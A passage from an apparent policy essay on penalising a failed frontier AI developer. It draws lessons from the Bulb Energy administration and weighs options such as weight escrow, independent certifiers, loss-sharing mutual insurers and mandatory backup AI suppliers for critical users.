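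This result owed much to luck. In late 2022, Bulb was officially forecast to cost £6.5 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Cost of bailing out failed firm Bulb Energy balloons to £6.5bn*. Energy prices then fell. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) attributes £1.28 billion of the claimed profit to the arrangement for buying wholesale energy as prices fell. Octopus, which bought Bulb, calculated that figure itself. The government had also rejected Ofgem's advice to fix some of Bulb's energy prices in advance. The administrators estimated that buying energy day by day saved £241 million, but it would have cost more if prices had risen.

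The procedure has a weaker record as a deterrent. Within a year, 29 suppliers failed even though their owners could lose their companies. The National Audit Office blamed the price rise for the failures, but also found that Ofgem's earlier approach to licensing and monitoring had made them more likely and more costly. The same threat might have more influence on the owners of a dominant AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because they would have far more to lose.

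### What would be harder with an AI developer

Bulb's administrators could buy gas and electricity on the open market, but an AI developer's administrators would have to keep one particular model running, often on other companies' computers. Those companies might demand payment in advance, as Bulb's and Octopus's energy suppliers demanded security. The administrators could give up the computing capacity used for training and keep only what customers needed, but this would pass large losses to the cloud companies.

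Staff would also be harder to keep. Octopus says it offered every Bulb employee a job and 94 percent stayed. AI researchers can easily find work with rivals, and many hold shares that would become worthless, like the owners'. The administrators could manage without most of the people who design new models, but they would need those who run the existing one, fix its security flaws and watch for misuse. They would probably have to offer these employees large bonuses from public money.

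The developer's most valuable asset would be its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Administrators would need access to the weights but would have to keep them secret from bidders, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's permission. A law could require developers to leave an encrypted copy with a trusted custodian, along with instructions for running the model, since the copy would be of little use without those instructions and the right computers.

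A sale that took ten months, as Bulb's did, would also be too slow. If open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best ones, a developer that stopped training would fall behind them well before the sale. The administrators should therefore aim to keep the service running for the six months or so that customers need to leave, and not rely on a sale. The most likely buyers would be other large developers, and a sale would make the buyer even larger and the next failure more damaging. Buying Bulb, for example, made Octopus Britain's third-largest energy supplier.

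None of this would help if the model itself were too dangerous to run. The administrators might then offer an older version or remove the dangerous features, if the developer had kept a version that customers could still use.

### Giving the decision to an independent body

An independent body could apply any of these penalties when a developer met a published trigger, such as misleading an auditor or refusing an inspection. Using such a body would not change F, but its members would not run the hospitals or armed forces that depend on the developer. They would also find it easier to impose a penalty the public could bear.

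Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If a certifier could withdraw that protection, doing so would expose the developer to lawsuits again without cutting off its customers' service. But the government would oversee the certifiers, so it could put pressure on a strict one or authorise a more lenient one.

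Triggers also have to keep up with the technology. Stetler's "adaptive eligibility criteria" would allow this, but officials who can adapt criteria can also relax them for a favoured developer. One safeguard would be to apply any change only to later breaches. Trout's 2024 proposal includes an expiry date for the public indemnity. Renewal would let legislators tighten the triggers outside a crisis, but would also give developers a chance to weaken them.

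A minister will probably keep some power to intervene. Ofgem needed the minister's consent to put Bulb into administration, and officials lifted the limit on deposit insurance for Silicon Valley Bank within a weekend. A law could make any override of the exclusion expire after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. Officials would then have time to deal with an emergency but would have to defend a longer exemption in public.

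### Making other developers pay

Developers that had to pay for one another's disasters would have their own reason to discipline an offender. Under Friedman's scheme, if a developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the others would cover the rest. He models this on the American associations through which insurers cover a failed competitor's customers. Riskier developers would pay larger shares, under a formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

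Friedman guards against moral hazard mainly by having the other developers pay only after the offender has used up its own money. This would ruin the offender without any official having to exclude it. But he would consider an exception for a firm whose survival might prevent greater harm, such as one close to a safety breakthrough or one whose staff and technology might go to a foreign competitor. A dominant developer would almost certainly claim this exception. He suggests that a developer spared under it could have to repay the others and lose access to government grants and legal protections.

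The scheme also works poorly for very large losses. If a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage, four rivals would each owe $20 billion of the remaining $80 billion. If they are the same size as the offender, this would take everything they own, and the state would face the failure of the whole industry. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, would prevent this, but the state would have to advance the money to victims and bear anything the industry never repaid.

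Sharing losses after a disaster may also do little to make developers supervise one another. In 1975, Congress required nuclear operators to share large losses, but they paid only after an accident. Trout notes that they did not form a mutual insurer or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident and after they had begun paying premiums in advance.

He therefore prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Each developer would have to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. If they didn't form a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Members would elect the mutual's board and could lend it engineers, so the mutual might understand their systems better than a government agency would.

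Every member of a mutual would share the cost of a disaster, so the mutual would have a reason to act before one happened. It could charge a careless member more or refuse cover until the member fixed a fault. But members compete with one another and might use a safety complaint to hold back the market leader. A right of appeal to a public regulator would reduce that risk.

Trout expects the mutual to have a monopoly, so if the law required insurance, expelling a member would force that member to shut down, and the state would again have to accept F or intervene. Higher premiums and conditions on cover would be more credible threats than expulsion. Even $2 billion of cover would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so the mutual's value would lie mostly in its inspections.

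### A second supplier for critical users

A state could make all of these penalties easier to impose by requiring hospitals, banks and military units to keep a second AI supplier ready. This would lower F, the first of the three levers described earlier. In the earlier example, customers needed 26 weeks to switch and the public lost 20 a week in the meantime, so F was 520, far above 150, the highest value at which the state would refuse a rescue. If prepared customers need only one week to switch, and they account for half of that weekly loss, F falls only to 270. They would have to account for about three-quarters of it before the state could let the developer fail.

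The requirement would therefore have to allow few exemptions, although critical users would ask for them because a second system costs money. A second contract would also achieve little if both suppliers used the same underlying model or the same data centres, or if the second supplier could not serve all the customers who switched to it at once.

Insurers could help enforce the requirement. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use chaos testing, which means deliberately causing failures to see whether a system copes. For example, an insurer could switch off a hospital's main model for an afternoon and check that the second one worked. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet insure, such as those caused by the failure of a company's AI model provider. A business without that cover would have its own reason to prepare for such a failure.

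The developer would lose some of its hold over customers, which might make it more careful even if the state never penalised it. But customers who could leave easily might also switch to a cheaper, less safe competitor.

### Whether developers would discount these penalties too

A developer that expects the state to abandon full exclusion may also expect it to abandon a narrower penalty. Governments have softened penalties even when enforcing them would not have caused a catastrophe. When Congress chose to fine nuclear contractors instead of making them repay their indemnity, it exempted seven of the most important contractors.

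A narrower penalty only has to be more likely than full exclusion, not certain. Suppose that removing the owners costs them 900 and the state does it half the time. The expected penalty after a disaster is then 450, compared with 250 for full exclusion. The state would have reason to remove them because doing so costs the public less than a full rescue. Milder penalties can also be combined. Neither a larger uninsured share nor a repayment plan that cost the developer 200 would deter it alone, but together they would if both were certain.

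This reply is strongest for money the developer has already paid, such as a deposit or a premium to a mutual. It is weakest for debts and bans that officials can relax later, because few voters notice a postponed repayment or a waiver for one model, while most notice a bailout. A government could therefore break a narrow promise with little damage to its reputation. Publishing every waiver, with the name of the official who approved it and the amount the developer saved, would make breaking the promise more damaging.
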